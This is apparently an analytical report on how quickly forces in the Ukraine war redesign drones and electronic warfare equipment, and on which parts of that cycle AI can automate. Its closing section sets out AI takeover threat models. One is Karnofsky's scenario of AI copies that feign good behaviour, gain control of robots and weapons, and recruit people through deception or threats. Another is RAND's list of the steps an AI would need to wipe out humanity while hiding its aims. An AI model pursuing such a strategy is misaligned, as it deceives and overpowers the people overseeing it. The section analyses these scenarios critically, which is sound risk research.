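Testing doesn't appear in the last column, probably because Ukrainian units can try a change in a nearby field and then in combat. Testing is harder for armies at peace. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said in a podcast interview, From the Crows Nest's *Adaptation as Advantage in Modern Warfare*, that coming up with ideas faster is useless if each idea then has to wait for a test range. Clark wants the US military to do more testing in simulation and to collect test data from units already deployed. The simulation would still include only the jamming that its programmers know about.

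### Cycle lengths that measure different things

Published estimates of the adaptation cycle range from hours to half a year. Hoagland's *I Saw Ukraine’s Rapid Adaptation Cycle in Action* (2026) reports that Ukrainian engineers often countered new jamming within days, and sometimes within hours. Clark and Patt's *Adapting to Win*, a Hudson Institute paper on US Navy procurement, puts the cycle for drone designers at a month or less and says they expect a breakthrough to work perhaps only once before the enemy copies or counters it. RealClearWorld's *Speed Not Scale Will Decide the Next War* (2026), an opinion piece, says a weapon loses some of its effect within weeks, and sometimes days. Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) gives two figures for Russia alone.

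| Estimate | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to days | Hoagland | Time to find a fix for a jammed drone |
| Two or three days | Defense.info | Time Russia needed to counter a Ukrainian innovation in 2024–25 |
| A month or less | Clark and Patt | A designer's innovation cycle |
| Two weeks to three months | Samuel Bendett, cited by CEPA | Cycle on which both sides develop new drones and defences |
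| Eight to twelve weeks | A Ukrainian major | Time between significant changes in drones or electronic warfare |
| Two to six months | Ferguson | Useful life of a new drone |
| Three to six months | Defense.info | How far Russian changes lag behind Ukrainian ones |

Most of these figures could be true at once. Suppose an army uses ten types of drone and each stays useful for 20 weeks. If it replaces them in turn, a new type appears every two weeks. An analyst who counts new types would report a two-week cycle, while a pilot who flies only one type would report 20 weeks.

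The time to find a fix (*T*) and the useful life of a drone (*U*) are also separate quantities in the formula for average effect, 1 − *d* × *T* / (*T* + *U*). If the enemy needs 12 weeks to stop each new version completely, a force that finds a fix in two days keeps 98 per cent of the effect on average, and one that takes a year keeps 19 per cent.

Hoagland writes that even the US military's process for urgent requests can take up to a year to field a first solution and up to two years to deploy it fully. Ordinary development is slower, and CEPA puts the American cycle at three or four years. It notes that the US Army was only beginning to buy heavy bomber drones in early 2026, although Ukraine had had them since spring 2022.

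The gap between Ukraine and the United States is large, but Hoagland's comparison overstates it. The Ukrainian figure covers a fix for the drones a unit has at hand, while the American one covers equipping a whole force. For fibre-optic drones, Ukraine took a week to do the first and more than a year to do the second.

The two figures from Defense.info are harder to reconcile. They might both be right if a jamming crew can find a new frequency in two or three days while a new Russian drone takes months, but the article doesn't make that distinction. The article is also unsigned and once wrongly calls the Shahed a Ukrainian drone. The shorter figure deserves some trust only because it matches what one of Molloy's interviewees says about Russian jamming.

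### How a weapon fades without redesign

The formula with *T* and *U* treats the loss as sudden, as though the drone worked perfectly until the countermeasure arrived. A gradual loss may be more realistic, because jammers reach one sector after another. An example with invented numbers shows what follows. A new weapon succeeds 60 per cent of the time, its success halves every eight weeks, and each redesign restores it to 60. If *h* is the time it takes for success to halve and *T* is now the interval between redesigns, the average success is

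60% × *h* / (*T* × ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*)),

where ln 2 is about 0.693. With a redesign every four weeks the average is about 51 per cent. It falls to 24 per cent with one every 26 weeks and to 13 per cent with one a year.

Redesigning more often than every four weeks gains little. Weekly redesign would raise the average from 51 to about 57 per cent but require four times as many redesigns. Crews would also have to learn a new version every week, and factories would never finish a production run.

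The eight-week halving time is invented, but it is close to that of the one real case with figures. Excalibur's fall from 55 to 7 per cent is almost exactly three halvings, and if it ran from January to July, each halving took about nine weeks. The true decline was probably slower, since many of the later shells went unobserved.

The example also assumes that success keeps falling towards zero, but many countermeasures don't work that well. If the weapon's success rate never fell below 30 per cent, yearly redesign would still give an average of about 37 per cent instead of 13. JDAM's success rate stayed above 60 per cent for much of 2023, with new guidance from May. This minimum could matter more than the halving time to a commander deciding how much to spend on redesign, but hardly anyone has published the figures needed to estimate it.

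### Why the opponent sets the pace

The halving time depends on the opponent as well as the weapon. The next table shows the same calculation for a quick opponent, who halves the weapon's success every two weeks, and for a slow one, who takes 26 weeks.

| Success halves every | Redesign every 4 weeks | Redesign every 26 weeks | Redesign every 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 32% | 7% | 3% |
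| 8 weeks | 51% | 24% | 13% |
| 26 weeks | 57% | 43% | 32% |

Only the ratio of the two times matters, so no fixed redesign interval is fast enough against every opponent. A force that redesigns once a year against the slow opponent does exactly as well as one that redesigns every four weeks against the quick one.

The war offers some evidence that opponents differ in this way, and that one opponent can change. In early 2022 Ukraine's large, slow Turkish-made TB2 drones destroyed vehicles in Russian armoured columns. Russia had electronic warfare systems that might have helped, but Defense.info reports that its centralised command failed to coordinate them. By mid-2022 Russia was deploying countermeasures systematically. The same article says that Russia needed a month or more to counter a Ukrainian innovation in early 2023, and that this time later fell to days. If that is even roughly right,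 the same drone would have become outdated much faster in 2024 than in 2022.

The pace of adaptation also varies along the front, so an outdated drone can keep working in one sector after it has become useless in the next.

An opponent can also learn from somebody else's war. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, argues in *Fast Following* (2026) that military lessons now travel within weeks. He had earlier examined what this means for Russia, China, Iran and North Korea in *Adaptation War* (2025), a report for the American think tank SCSP. If these countries share what they learn, a weapon could lose some of its effect against an army that has never faced it.

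The idea that the outcome depends on both sides' learning is older than this war. *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (2011) borrows the Red Queen from *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. In its model, the insurgents are the Red Queen and sometimes get slightly ahead of the military, the "Blue King", by adapting. The model reproduced how the timing of fatal attacks on coalition troops changed within individual provinces of Afghanistan and Iraq. This supports the idea, but the model tracks days on which troops were killed, and those deaths depend on much besides weapons.

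### The model of Clark, Crone and Patt

*The Quick and the Dead* (2026), a Hudson Institute report by Clark, Crone and Patt, makes the boldest claim for adapting quickly. It concludes from an analytical model that a force that adapts faster over repeated engagements can decisively defeat one with better firepower and equipment. The report describes adaptation as a loop in which combat and intelligence produce data, developers use the data to update software, tactics and equipment, and the force receives the tested changes before the enemy can react.

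The advantage comes from spreading a change through the whole force between engagements. A clever decision during a fight helps only the unit that made it, and the enemy's next countermeasure can cancel it.

Their argument assumes that the two forces fight often enough to learn from each other and that they have access to much the same technology. As examples of that technology, Clark lists digital communications, sensors and software-defined radios, which anyone can now buy. He said in the podcast interview that he sees no new invention coming that would give one side a lasting lead, as nuclear weapons once did. If he is wrong, the better-equipped force could win no matter how slowly it learned.

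Another invented example, separate from the Hudson model, shows how a force with worse weapons can succeed more often by redesigning them faster. Army A's weapons succeed 60 per cent of the time when new, and it redesigns them every 26 weeks. Army B's weapons start at 40 per cent, but it redesigns them every four weeks. Between redesigns, both armies' success rates halve every eight weeks, and both attack equally often. A has the higher success rate until week eight, when B completes its second redesign. B overtakes A in total successes in the fifteenth week, and over the half-year it averages 34 per cent against A's 24.

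If A can win the war in three months, or destroy B's workshops in that time, B's faster learning comes too late. The Hudson result therefore depends heavily on the word "repeated". Its main example is the Black Sea, where a small Ukrainian force kept changing the hulls, payloads and software of its sea drones, sank Russian warships and drove the fleet from open water. That campaign lasted years, long enough for adaptation to make a difference. Ukrainian missiles also sank ships there, including the fleet's flagship in April 2022, so the drones were only partly responsible for the outcome.

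Speed is also decisive only against a slower opponent. Clark attributes the stalemate on land partly to Russia learning to keep up. In the earlier example, two armies that both redesign every four weeks would each average 51 per cent and neither would gain an advantage, but either would quickly fall behind if it stopped.

*Beyond the Battlefield* reports a similar result from a second simulation, a model of the Russia–Ukraine war in which attackers and defenders learn as they fight. The side that adapts fastest in protecting and repairing vital infrastructure gains the long-term edge. That is a different task from redesigning drones, so the result is loose support at best. Such models can show that faster learning can outweigh better equipment, but showing that it did so in Ukraine would take data on how quickly each army spread its changes and how much effectiveness each change restored.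 Neither army publishes that data.

### Is constant redesign the only way to stay effective?

In a long war against an opponent who adapts within weeks, a force that stops redesigning will need many more machines for the same result, and may reach a point where it can't build enough. This claim holds up much better than the general rule that machine-heavy forces stay effective only through constant redesign, which is too strong.

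The best evidence for the narrower version comes from Excalibur, the first JDAM kits and Skydio's X2, which stayed the same while the jamming around them increased. However, these cases became public because the weapons failed so badly. A weapon that keeps working is less likely to prompt a confidential assessment, so the average weapon probably declines more slowly than these did.

Building extra resistance to jamming into the original design, as in Storm Shadow and the air-dropped GBU-39, can delay the need for a redesign. This costs more at the start, so it suits a missile better than a drone that costs a few hundred dollars.

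A force has to keep changing the part of a drone that the enemy is attacking, but it can leave most of the machine alone. The pilots' radio-controlled FPV drones are still useful after years of jamming because engineers changed the radios, while the layout of frame, motors and warhead stayed largely the same. Russia's Molniya drone has likewise used several kinds of control link on the same airframe.

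A force can make up for a lack of redesign for a time by producing more weapons. In the example with a halving time of eight weeks, each doubling of output offsets eight weeks of decline. Without redesign, the force needs 9.5 times as many weapons for the same number of successes after half a year, and about 90 times as many after a year. Molloy reports that Ukraine's use of drones rose from about 10,000 a month in 2024 to more than 200,000 in 2025. A twentyfold increase like that would offset only about 35 weeks of decline. A second one would require four million drones a month. The most optimistic output Molloy cites is 20 million a year, or about 1.7 million a month.

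Launching more drones works much better when the countermeasure stops a fixed share of them and doesn't improve after that. Russia outpaced even an improving defence by launching more of its jet drones. CSIS's *Out-Adapting the Enemy* argues that large numbers help but are efficient only in an army that also adapts from the bottom up.

Changes of tactics are the clearest exception, since they can restore an effect with the same equipment. Clark and Patt report that Russia partly restored the effectiveness of its Iskander ballistic missiles by changing their flight path. The defenders then needed slow and costly upgrades to their Patriot systems. Russia's change may have required new software, so it is a borderline case between a change of tactics and a redesign. A clearer example of a change in tactics comes from the Red Sea, where Yemen's Houthi movement attacked ships with drones and missiles.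 US forces first used up expensive missiles in defence. By Clark's account, they then learned to rely more on guns, electronic warfare and other cheaper means.

New tactics can have drawbacks. Russian troops protected their armoured vehicles from drones by leaving them behind and attacking on foot, but CEPA notes that this also limited how far and how fast they could advance after a breakthrough. Tactical changes count against the claim about redesign, but not against a broader claim that the force has to keep learning, because people in the force still have to work out the tactics.

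Finally, a force may need its weapons to work only once, because countermeasures introduced afterwards cannot reverse the enemy's losses. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked airbases across Russia with 117 drones. Ferguson cites reports that Russian defences, mainly jamming, stopped about half of them. Defense.info gives estimates ranging from 13 to 41 strategic aircraft destroyed or damaged by the rest.

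## How much of the redesign can be automated

The US Air Force has spent years trying to speed up one kind of redesign work and to pass parts of it to machines. Its 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing reprograms the electronic warfare equipment on military aircraft, which means changing the equipment's threat data or software but not its hardware. In September 2023 the wing's commander, Colonel Joshua Koslov, said that F-15 fighters and B-52 bombers had been getting updates once a quarter. Breaking Defense's *180 minutes to kill* (2023) reported that he wanted the wing to answer an urgent new threat within three hours. Nine months later he said that more than half of the wing's 70 or so systems had roughly reached that target.

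### From a recorded signal to a loaded file

A modern warplane carries a mission data file, a digital library that its equipment uses to recognise radar and radio signals and choose a response. If an enemy radar starts sending a signal that isn't in the library, the aircraft may not recognise the danger, though its sensors can still record the signal.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*, after the aircraft lands, its unit sends the recordings to a reprogramming centre in the United States. Engineers there work out what has changed and whether it justifies a new file. If it does, they rework the file and send it back. Each type of aircraft needs its own format, and somebody at the air base has to load the file before the next flight.

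The engineers also have to decide how much checking they can skip. In *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming*, Aronson describes a risk matrix that one of the wing's squadrons tried out in exercises. It estimates the risk of using a file that has had only a quick review, so commanders can choose between flying with it now and waiting for a better-tested one.

The wing timed its reprogramming in early 2024 in an exercise called Rapid Raven. According to Aronson's *Rapid Raven 24-1*, the exercise began with an emergency request for new files because of an unfamiliar, complex transmitter. The planners chose threats in several frequency bands so that most of the wing's systems would need reprogramming. Everyone involved noted how long the work took and what slowed it down.

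The public evidence for the result is a remark Koslov made at a conference that June, which two publications quote differently. In Breaking Defense's *Rapid Raven*, more than half of the systems are "underneath or exceeding the deadline". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Slashed EW Update Time From Weeks to Hours*, they are "near or underneath" it, so some may have missed the deadline. Koslov didn't name the systems. According to Breaking Defense, the newest ones probably did best, because they have spare computing power and software that is easy to change. Some older systems run on decades-old electronics with their own data formats.

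Three hours and a quarter of a year also measure different things, because the quarter was the interval between scheduled releases and three hours is the time for a rush job. The starting point seems to have changed too. In 2023 the clock was to start when a pilot detected the threat, but in Breaking Defense's account of the 2024 result it starts when the wing receives the intelligence. There could be a long delay between detection and receipt, because Koslov said in 2023 that there was no way to move terabytes of data from the front that fast.

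The target covers only threat data. Updating an aircraft's flight software takes months, according to *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a report by the research organisation RAND.

AI had little to do with the improvement. Koslov credited most of it to better procedures, and the wing's chief engineer listed AI tools among the things that could make the work faster in future. Relaxing secrecy rules can help too, since staff lose a lot of time moving data between computer systems with different classification levels.

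A fast update helps only if crews install it. At a Red Flag air combat exercise, a fighter unit "lost" several aircraft to a simulated threat that was missing from its files. The wing sent a new file in time for the next mission, but the unit didn't know it had arrived, flew without it and lost aircraft again. Once the crews loaded the file, the losses stopped.

### Where the wing stands in 2026

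Koslov's successor, Colonel Larry Fenner, refused to set a target in hours because people might relax once they had met it. In DefenseScoop's *‘We can go faster’ on EW reprogramming, Air Force spectrum warfare commander* (2024), he said he wanted machines to eventually replace some of the people in the process. That December his engineers were still searching the recordings themselves, and Fenner most wanted a tool that would pick out unfamiliar signals for them. He had seen promising products at a trade show but was "not sold yet". The wing can only recommend purchases, so he couldn't have bought one himself.

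By then, one of the wing's squadrons had halved the time it needed to produce files for the Marine Corps' F-35 fighters, saving days. That means production still took days, far longer than the three-hour target.

The wing also designs waveforms, the specially shaped signals that a jammer sends. By September 2025 it had halved the time needed to reprogram them in some cases, according to Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025). Staff build a waveform, test it, study the results and refine it, and they have limited laboratory space. Airmen were still developing the waveforms and checking the mission data files when a general visited in March 2026, according to Weichel's *ACC command team gets inside look at Air Force’s EMSO wing* (2026). That article gives no times, so Koslov's remark from 2024 is still the best public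 measure of the wing's speed.

Even three hours may be too slow. Vedula and colleagues concluded that to keep up with the most advanced threats, Air Force equipment would have to detect a change and respond within seconds to minutes, which is impossible if the aircraft has to land first.

### Radios and jammers that learn during the fight

The alternative is equipment that works out its own response, which engineers call cognitive. *Cognitive RF Systems* (Haigh, 2026), a talk by a consultant in AI for embedded computers, describes a system that observes the signals around it, chooses an action, compares the effect with what it expected and adjusts its next choice. A drone radio that always switches channels when it detects jamming is not cognitive, because it follows a fixed rule and doesn't change that rule with experience.

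Jamming is harder to evaluate than radio communication, because a radio can check whether its messages arrive, while a jammer has to infer from the enemy's behaviour whether the jamming worked.

Learning takes time, and the enemy can change its methods in the meantime. Suppose a radio needs a hundredth of a second to test each of its 40 channels, or 0.4 seconds to test them all. If the enemy changes its jamming every ten seconds, the radio spends 4 per cent of its time on tests, but this rises to 80 per cent if the jamming changes every half second.

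A radio can't test every combination of its settings. Haigh says a single transceiver can have more than 1,000 adjustable settings. Even if each had only two positions, the number of combinations would have about 300 digits. The radio therefore has to estimate how most combinations would perform from the few it has tried. It may not get many tries, because a rare type of signal can be deadly when it has been observed only once or not at all.

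Haigh proposes combining data with what engineers already know about physics. In one method, engineers train a neural network in advance on a large collection of signals. During the mission, only a small final part of the network learns from new examples. That part needs little data and computing power, so it can learn on the equipment itself.

Parts of this already work. The U.S. Army's *Army fast-tracks adaptable radars for congested environments* describes a research radar that learns the pattern of interference around it and moves to clear frequencies. In February 2025 the American manufacturer Raytheon announced that it had flight-tested an AI-based radar warning receiver on an F-16, according to Shephard's *Raytheon completes flight test on AI-powered radar system for fourth-generation aircraft* (2025). EurAsian Times' *U.S. Tests World’s 1st AI-Powered Radiation Warning Receiver* adds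 that the receiver could analyse and rank threats, but that countering them in real time was still a goal. In June 2026 Haigh was still advising developers to move towards full learning in small steps.

A learning radio does some of the work of a reprogramming centre, but it can't replace one. It is limited to what its hardware can do, so if a jammer covers its whole frequency range, somebody still has to fit a new radio. What it learns stays on one aircraft or drone unless it can transmit the information, which is difficult under jamming. It may also receive too little of an unfamiliar signal to interpret it, which is why Koslov wanted to pool recordings from sensors all over the world.

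Equipment that learns is also harder to test. A reprogramming centre can check a file before anyone flies with it, but a system that keeps learning will behave differently after it has been checked. Haigh therefore wants testers to examine how the system learns, including how quickly it adapts and whether it can identify when its outputs are uncertain.

### Noticing a failure and finding its cause

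Reprogramming covers only some of the seven steps from failure to fix, and AI has made more progress on some of the seven than on others. The cycle begins with contact with the enemy, when somebody has to notice that a weapon is doing worse than it should. Warships and aircraft record a lot of data on their own performance. In *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance* (Taylor, 2026), the admiral in charge of the US Navy's combat systems says the war let his office watch those systems in use and send fixes to ships at sea sooner after finding a weakness. Collecting such data depends more on good sensors and connections than on AI. A cheap drone that crashes behind enemy lines, though, may leave only the video that reached its pilot.

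Finding the cause is harder to automate because it mixes reasoning with handling equipment. *Project Fetch* (November 2025) describes a small experiment on this mix by the AI company Anthropic. Eight employees with no robotics expertise formed two teams of four and tried to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. The team allowed to use Anthropic's model Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting the computers to the robot and its sensors, where the teams had to find out why things weren't working.

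With only two teams, some of the difference may come from who was on them. The robot was also a commercial product with documentation, unlike a captured drone, and AI models have improved greatly since then. But people did all the physical handling, and a fault in a drone workshop is often a loose antenna or a dirty connector that somebody has to look at.

### Designing the fix

AI has made the most progress in software. As of late 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Many fixes in the drone war are about this size, such as the change that let Ukrainian pilots take off with a weak radio signal and turn it up later.

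Even so, Google DeepMind found that people had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of its code changes, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). It also found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. The 88 per cent doesn't measure how much work is left for people, because a contribution could be a one-line comment or most of the thinking. But a fix that takes several code changes would nearly always involve a person. The company's view may be shifting. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

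The US Army has tried to bring this kind of help to soldiers in the field. Breaking Defense's *‘All about time’* (2025) describes an early prototype that combines a language model with the Army's software for simulating threats. A soldier would name the enemy system and the equipment at hand, and the tool would write the code for a suitable waveform. The Army wanted to cut reprogramming from weeks or months to days or hours. In a trial earlier that year, soldiers used the simulation software alone to generate a signal that jammed a digital radio. In July 2025 the language model was still not approved to run on sensitive networks, and approval often takes several months.

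Goldman and Grossman (2026) explain in *From Data to Victory* that AI became so good at programming because the internet holds a huge amount of code to learn from and a computer can easily check whether a program works. Warfare offers neither advantage, since good data are scarce and whether an answer is right depends on the enemy. By this argument, AI should do best on the parts of a redesign that a computer can test, such as whether new software still flies the drone, and worst on questions that only combat can answer.

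Engineers have also used AI to design radio hardware. A Princeton-led team trained a neural network to predict how patterns of metal on a chip would handle radio waves, then used software to search for patterns with the desired properties. The team reported in *Nature Communications* in 2024 that this produced designs in minutes. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the team, warned that the software also proposed faulty layouts that people had to correct. A factory still needs weeks or months to make a new chip, so a drone maker in a hurry will usually look for a radio already on sale.

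### Choosing and running tests

Someone who doesn't know why a drone fails has to decide what to try next, and a good choice saves many trials. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research. People or AI models designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments, which separated judgement from programming ability. It compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 recruited experts. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with the computing power that the experiments used. AI models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

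If the same advantage held for drones, a team that now needs 23 test flights to find a fault would need ten. Whether it would hold is unknown. The experiments in TasteVal ran entirely on computers, which repeat a trial exactly and return clean results. The result of a test flight depends on the wind, the battery and how well somebody soldered the antenna, and the enemy's jammer isn't available for testing. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about AI research.

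Computers can also run some of the tests. The US Navy says that automated tests, together with software copies of its ships' systems, help it judge sooner whether an update is ready. These tests can catch an update that breaks something, but they can't detect an unknown countermeasure.

Laboratory results can also overstate how well a design performs, so someone has to test the version that will fly. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that the best object-recognition models that can run on small onboard computers do about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions.

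### Production, delivery and retraining

Factories have made some products without people for decades. At the Japanese company Fanuc, robots have been building other robots since the early 2000s, sometimes for up to 30 days with nobody present. Such a factory makes much the same product month after month, whereas a drone line has to change whenever a radio or camera becomes outdated. Tesla found flexible automation hard when it tried to build its Model 3 car largely with robots, and in 2018 Elon Musk admitted that "excessive automation" had been a mistake. Both cases predate today's AI, which should make robots easier to reprogram for a new part, but people still have to install the machines and supply them with materials.

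Cheap labour also reduces the incentive to automate. A Ukrainian maker of drones and electronics told Steckler that its average worker earns $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American worker earns. At that wage, a $100,000 robot costs as much as almost 17 years of one worker's wages, so it would have to replace several people to pay for itself during the war.

A mission data file or a retrained model can be sent across the world in minutes if the link has enough capacity, but a new antenna has to go by road. AI can save some time by planning the route and predicting which units will run out of supplies, but drivers still have to make the trip.

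Drone pilots could need less retraining if software takes over more of the flying. Soldiers cited by Steckler say an FPV pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. An update to guidance software can improve thousands of drones without pilot training, but the people who launch and command them still need to know what the new version does and when to trust it.

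### What AI can't yet do

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. He uses autonomous drones as his example and draws on interviews with American officials, companies and researchers, and with members of Ukraine's armed forces. His method can show that an obstacle exists and how it works, but not how many months of delay it causes. For judging what can be automated, it is more useful to group the obstacles by whether they come from the technology, from physical work or from rules and habits, because each kind would have to be removed in a different way.

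The technical obstacles are greatest where software has to interpret an unfamiliar scene. A drone may recognise a tank but be unable to tell whether it has already been destroyed. Models that can reason about images are more capable, but small drones lack the computing power to run them fast enough. Waymo still keeps people on call to help its driverless cars remotely, even though the cars carry far more equipment than a small drone and drive in familiar cities.

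Steckler describes a "seesaw effect" in AI development, in which fixing one fault creates another. When developers trained driverless cars on crash data, the cars learned to swerve so violently that they crashed more often. An AI that retrains a drone's software after each failure could also introduce new faults, and it would need new tests to find them.

Some of these limits will probably ease soon. Onboard computers keep improving, and the results from TasteVal suggest that AI models' ability to choose experiments is improving over months rather than years. The shortage of images of new disguises may last longer.

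### What needs hands or machines on site

Other steps would need physical work even if AI models made no mistakes. According to Steckler, fitting AI software to Ukraine's many handmade, 3D-printed and factory-built drones takes hours of engineering. The catapults that launch larger drones break after about 20 launches, and there are too few of them. At sea, a gull can fly into an uncrewed boat's air intake, with no one aboard to clear it.

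Robots could in principle do all of these jobs. At present, people would have to build the robots, bring them to the front and keep them running under fire, and the robots could themselves break down or be attacked. A workshop far behind the front would be easier to automate, but every drone would then have to travel there and back.

Raw materials and parts limit the work too. Steckler expects that even in an all-out war the United States couldn't quickly replace the Chinese batteries, magnets and simple chips that drones need, because alternative factories don't exist yet. An AI could help design those factories, but building them would still take longer than writing code.

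### What institutions don't permit

Many delays come from purchasing, permits and users' doubts rather than from the limits of the technology. Fenner couldn't buy a tool for his own wing, and the Army's waveform generator was waiting for a permit. In 2024, during the fighting with the Houthis, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI-based update. A defence official told Steckler that the captain was unsure about using it in combat. The update was available to the ship, but nobody had prepared the crew to rely on it.

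Large programmes have the same problem. The Pentagon launched its Replicator initiative in 2023 and promised thousands of autonomous drones and boats within two years. By the August 2025 deadline, it had delivered hundreds. Two officials who worked on the initiative blamed the bureaucracy, including a selection committee on which some officers may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. Limited factory capacity also contributed.

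Rules on the use of force slow fighting more than they slow redesign. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, and pilots in recent wars waited between five minutes and an hour for permission to attack. The policy affects redesign indirectly, because the military has to show that a changed weapon still leaves commanders enough control.

Ukraine's experience suggests that these limits can be loosened under pressure. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system, and it has since cut this to as little as two weeks. Accepting more failures made this possible without new technology, and those failures are affordable when the drones are cheap. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," a soldier told Steckler.

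Steckler wants to keep some of the obstacles. Replicator bought many Switchblade drones, which had performed poorly in Ukraine because early tests hadn't prepared them for heavy jamming. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its central testing office by almost three quarters, and two former directors of the office warned that soldiers could get weapons that fail in combat. A force that ignored every rule could field its changes sooner, but they would still have the faults that tests would have found.

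He expects a war against an equal opponent to lower most of the barriers. Political will can shorten a purchase from years to weeks, but it can't quickly produce a trained crew or a battery factory.

### When only the design gets faster

The gain from automation depends on how much of the cycle it touches. If a share *f* of the total time *T* goes into work that AI makes *s* times as fast, the new total is

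*T* × (1 − *f* + *f* / *s*).

The next table applies this to two hypothetical examples, a software change and a fix that needs a new part. In both examples, AI makes diagnosis and design ten times as fast and changes nothing else. The last two rows use the earlier formula for average effect, with an opponent who needs eight weeks to stop each version completely.

| | Software fix | New part |
|---|---|---|
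| Diagnosis and design | 7 days | 14 days |
| Testing | 3 days | 7 days |
| Production | none | 42 days |
| Delivery and retraining | 4 days | 21 days |
| Total without AI | 14 days | 84 days |
| Total with AI | 7.7 days | 71.4 days |
| Average effect without AI | 80% | 40% |
| Average effect with AI | 88% | 44% |

AI nearly halves the time for the software fix but shortens the time for the new part by only 15 per cent. Even if diagnosis and design were instant, the new part would still take ten weeks. Halving the time for production, delivery and retraining instead would bring the average effect to about 52 per cent, more than the tenfold gain in design would.

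The durations are guesses, but the ranking holds whenever production and delivery take up most of the time, as they did with Ukraine's fibre-optic drones. Military targeting offers a comparison. Steckler cites an official at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who said that image recognition had let the military process 1,000 targets a day, up from under 100, and that adding Claude raised this to 5,000. Steckler thinks the faster strikes on Iran still brought no strategic success, because choosing targets wasn't the obstacle.

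A force can prepare for this by buying radios that cover a wide range of frequencies. The next change of band is then a software fix, which AI can speed up a great deal. Such radios cost more and may perform less well than ones built for a single band, and they help only against countermeasures that stay within their frequency range.

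## Would an AI adversary still need people?

AI speeds up designing a new drone part much more than making and delivering it, which still takes people. An AI adversary might therefore depend on the people it was fighting, and they could weaken its machines by refusing to help. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether such a refusal would be enough to stop it.

### Karnofsky's case that AI could win

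Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 on his blog Cold Takes that AI systems could defeat all of humanity if they tried. He set aside the question of why they would try. The AIs in his main example are no smarter than people, and each can do only what a person could do remotely from a computer.

The AI systems' advantage is their number. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first such system could use the same computers to run many copies. Karnofsky estimated that they could run several hundred million copies for a year, over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and reserves. He used figures from a forecasting report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumed that the system would arrive around 2036. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

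An AI adversary of that size would have plenty of engineers. Redesign probably occupies thousands of people in Ukraine, and this AI could put more copies than that on a single drone model. But the copies couldn't do physical work on their own, and Karnofsky expects people to give them the means. He describes AIs that mostly behave well while companies and armies give them control of more robots and weapons, and that win human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises. He compares these AIs to rebels who avoid hopeless uprisings and wait for a real chance.

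### Four premises for optimism

An optimist could answer that the AI's weapons would stop working before it won. That answer needs four premises:

1. A machine-heavy force loses its effect against an opponent who adapts, unless somebody keeps redesigning its machines.
2. Redesign includes work that AI can't do without human hands.
3. An AI adversary couldn't secure those hands.
4. It couldn't win before their absence told.

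This argument is a reconstruction. It combines claims by several authors who were answering different questions, and none of them defends all four premises.

Analysts who study human armies make the claim that machines become less effective unless they are redesigned. SCSP's *Offset X Evolved* (2025) treats speed of adaptation as the main military advantage today and predicts that a force that can change overnight will decisively defeat one that takes years to buy equipment. The Hudson Institute model by Clark, Crone and Patt supports a similar conclusion.

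The clearest source on whether drones would still need human hands is *Ukraine Just Demonstrated What AGI War Could Look Like*, a June 2025 essay in Time by Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge. Law thinks even drones run by a very capable AI would probably need human caretakers.

None of these authors defends the last two premises outright. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, comes closest in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team listed four things an AI would need to do to wipe out humanity. It would have to adopt that objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running once nobody was left to support it. The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing, but that somebody might plausibly build an AI with all of them.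 Vermeer therefore regards the need for human help as a serious but surmountable hurdle for the AI. His study also concerns extinction, and an AI could defeat humanity without killing everyone.

The optimistic argument depends on all four of its premises being true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be only 41 per cent. They aren't independent, since a long war makes both the weapons' declining effectiveness and the lack of people to do the work matter more. Even if one of the premises were false, an AI adversary could still lose for other reasons.

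### Mature drones and large numbers

Drone technology might one day mature enough that new countermeasures hardly matter. In *Drone Wars Endgame*, the pseudonymous forum writer RussellThor (2024) predicted that jamming would lose out once designers perfected jam-resistant radio links or replaced them with optical links. Another participant replied that optical links between moving machines were still unreliable.

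The war has since supported half of the prediction. Fibre-optic cables and machine vision made jamming much less useful, but both armies then turned to nets, shotguns, smoke and disguises. So far the contest has moved to another part of the drone each time instead of ending, though two or three years of evidence can't show that it will never end.

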